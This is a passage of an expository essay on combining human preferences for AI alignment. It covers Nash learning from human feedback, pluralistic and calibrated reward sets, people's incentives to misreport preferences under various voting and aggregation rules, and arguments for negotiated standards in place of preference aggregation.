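Nash learning from human feedback uses comparisons directly to find the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against any rival policy (this is a different idea from the Nash product). Against a fixed rival, the method's gradient is the average of people's win-rate gradients, but the rival changes during training. Halpern and colleagues compare the method with ordinary reward fitting by the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the policy's average utility. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and people choose the option they prefer with probability σ(η × utility gap). For large η, the ratio is at least about η for reward fitting without a KL penalty and at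 most about η/2 for Nash learning. No rule can do better than Nash learning with one anonymous comparison per person.

### One policy or several

All of these rules choose one policy for everyone, which suits decisions that people have to share. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) accepts that people may agree closely enough on safety for a single standard, but proposes keeping several policies for questions on which beliefs and cultures differ. It describes three ways to use them, adapted from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024). The system can show several answers together or merge them into a consensus statement. It can use the policy that best matches the user's stated preference, or it can draw a policy at random for each request so that its outputs mirror the spread of views.

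A single averaged objective can train a steerable model if the model receives the preference as an input. The earlier objective, which scores a set of answers by its best member, can also train a model to offer several views. But letting everyone steer has a social downside, because personalisation can narrow what people see and reinforce what they already believe, as Halpern and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey.

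Averaging rewards generally doesn't produce responses in proportion to people's preferences. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider two groups of almost equal size that prefer different responses. Without a KL penalty, both ordinary reward fitting and Nash learning always give the slightly larger group's response, and a tiny shift in group sizes reverses the result. With a KL penalty, the split depends on β. If 60% of people prefer response *a* to response *b* and the reference model chooses each equally often, the policy fitted to their pooled choices gives *a* 60% of the time at β = 1 but 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

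Optimising an averaged objective can reproduce the population's distribution of answers exactly if each person's objective is a prediction loss instead of a reward. Let p_λ(y) be the probability that person λ would give answer y, and let that person's loss be −Σ_y p_λ(y) log π(y). Averaging over people replaces p_λ with the population's average distribution, and the loss is lowest when π equals that distribution. The same π also minimises the average of KL(p_λ ‖ π). Minimising the average of KL(π ‖ p_λ) instead gives the geometric mean of the p_λ, as in the earlier section on KL penalties.

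Mirroring people's favourite answers can be inefficient, though. In the earlier example, always giving the compromise is worth 6.9 to both A and B, while giving each favourite half the time is worth only 4.55 to each. Kim and colleagues still count this mirroring as Pareto efficient. They call it random dictatorship, because it is equivalent to drawing a person at random and giving that person's favourite. Their condition concerns single responses that everyone prefers, so it allows a lottery that is worse for everyone in expectation.

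Pairwise comparisons alone don't determine how many people have each response as their favourite. If half the population ranks three responses a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a, every pair splits 50–50. The same is true if the rankings are b, a, c and c, a, b. But b is nobody's favourite in the first population and half the people's favourite in the second. Kim and colleagues work out which population shares are consistent with the comparisons. Their policy chooses each group's favourite with a probability of at least a fixed fraction of that group's share. This ignores lower-ranked preferences, so it can miss a compromise that everyone would accept.

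Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues instead train a weighted set of reward functions. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward functions that score the first higher matches the share of people who prefer it. A small set can come close to this. If we draw k people at random and use their reward functions, the expected squared error for a pair with a true share of p is p(1−p)/k, which is at most 0.01 with 25 people. A single reward function must score one response higher, so its squared error on a 60–40 split is at least 0.16.

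Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for one prompt with known shares. Halpern and colleagues instead add one reward model at a time, training each to reduce the remaining error. In their tests, these sets were better calibrated than the best possible single reward function. Averaging the usual comparison loss wouldn't produce such a set, because every model would learn the same pooled reward.

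A calibrated set may include extreme views. The paper proves that removing the most extreme reward functions does limited damage, but the guarantee is loose. For example, if only reward functions that disagree with a randomly chosen person on more than 60% of pairs are removed, the set's error could rise from 0.01 to 0.12.

### Incentives to misreport

People who know how a system combines their preferences may gain by misstating them. Under a plain sum of reported utilities, B could triple every number and receive 90% of the training data. If scores must be between 0 and 1, people can still gain by misstating them within those limits. Suppose two people score one reply at 1, a compromise at 0.7 and another reply at 0, while a third person scores them 0, 0.7 and 1. The totals are 2, 2.1 and 1, so the compromise wins. If one of the first two lowers the compromise's score to 0.5, its total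 falls to 1.9 and that person's favourite wins.

Other voting rules have the same weakness. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule picks one winner from people's rankings and at least three options can win, either someone can sometimes gain by misreporting or one person always decides. Random dictatorship avoids both problems by using chance. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes another way to avoid them when preferences have a single peak, meaning that people like options less the further they are from their ideal.

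Suppose three people want replies of 100, 200 and 600 words. If each person's loss is the squared distance from their ideal length, averaging the gradients equally leads to 300 words. The third person can then get 600 words by claiming to want 1,500. If each loss is the plain distance, every gradient has length 1 and training settles at the median, 200 words. The third person gains nothing by exaggerating, because it doesn't make their gradient longer. Scaling the gradients of the squared distances to unit length has the same effect, at least in one dimension.

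Critch's rule gives people a reason to misreport their beliefs as well as their values. In the cake example with equal starting weights, suppose Bob claims to think red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's 0.5, so the robot splits the cake. If it is green, Bob still gets the whole cake. Calculated with each person's real beliefs, the lie raises Bob's expected utility from 27 to 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29 and lowers Alice's from 27 to 18. Critch also warns that people may exaggerate how well they would do without an agreement.

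Developers can train a rule to resist manipulation. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe a penalty that researchers use for learned auctions. It measures how much a participant could gain from the best possible lie:

max over false reports of u_i(false report) − u_i(true report)

Training has to search for that lie at every step. A weak search underestimates the penalty, so the rule looks truthful when it isn't.

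Kim and colleagues settle for limiting the damage a group can do. A group that makes up a share w of the population can't raise the probability of its favourite above γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. With γ₁ = 1, this limit equals the group's share, but with γ₁ = 0.5, a group of 10% could reach 55%. How well the limit protects others therefore depends heavily on γ₁.

### Whether preferences are the right input

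Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to aggregating preferences at all. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that the judgments collected for training are often not personal preferences. An annotator who decides which of two replies is more harmful is applying a standard. If most annotators overlook demeaning language about a minority, a model trained on the average of their judgments learns to overlook it too, and more labels from the same people won't help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest relying more on the people most affected by the harm. In some cases they would allow a veto, for instance for copyright holders whose work most users would happily see copied.

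Averaging provides only the soft veto described earlier, so a developer who wants a strict veto has to remove the forbidden responses first and then average over the remaining ones. The result can then be efficient only among the permitted policies.

Respecting every preference can also conflict with personal freedom. The Stanford chapter retells a 1970 example by the economist Amartya Sen about a prude, a lewd person and a controversial book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than have the lewd person read it. The lewd person would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. If each decides only about their own reading, the lewd person reads the book. This is not Pareto efficient, because both would prefer the prude to read it, but that would require overriding the prude's choice. A developer can avoid this conflict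 by counting only people's preferences about their own lives. But people also have reasonable preferences about what others receive, such as not wanting strangers to get bomb-making instructions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing aggregation with standards that the people affected negotiate for each role an AI system plays. They think that using one system to optimise all of humanity's preferences would be computationally intractable, concentrate power and suit no developer's incentives. Even if people never agree, they argue, systems could follow standards that people would accept under fair conditions. They add that agreeing on a few norms is easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's utilities.

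That is plausible for broad principles, but norms conflict too. Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey that a written list of principles comes from aggregating people's preferences about principles, and that someone still has to decide what to do when those principles conflict. Negotiation also depends on what each party could do without an agreement, so we still have to choose a baseline.

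A defender of averaging can accept much of the objection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate the rule a system uses from the goal it serves, and they treat preferences as evidence about what people value. A developer could therefore average judgments about whether a reply meets agreed standards. The mathematics would be the same, but a Pareto-efficient result would mean that no standard could be met better without meeting another worse. A different result might still make someone better off without making anyone else worse off.
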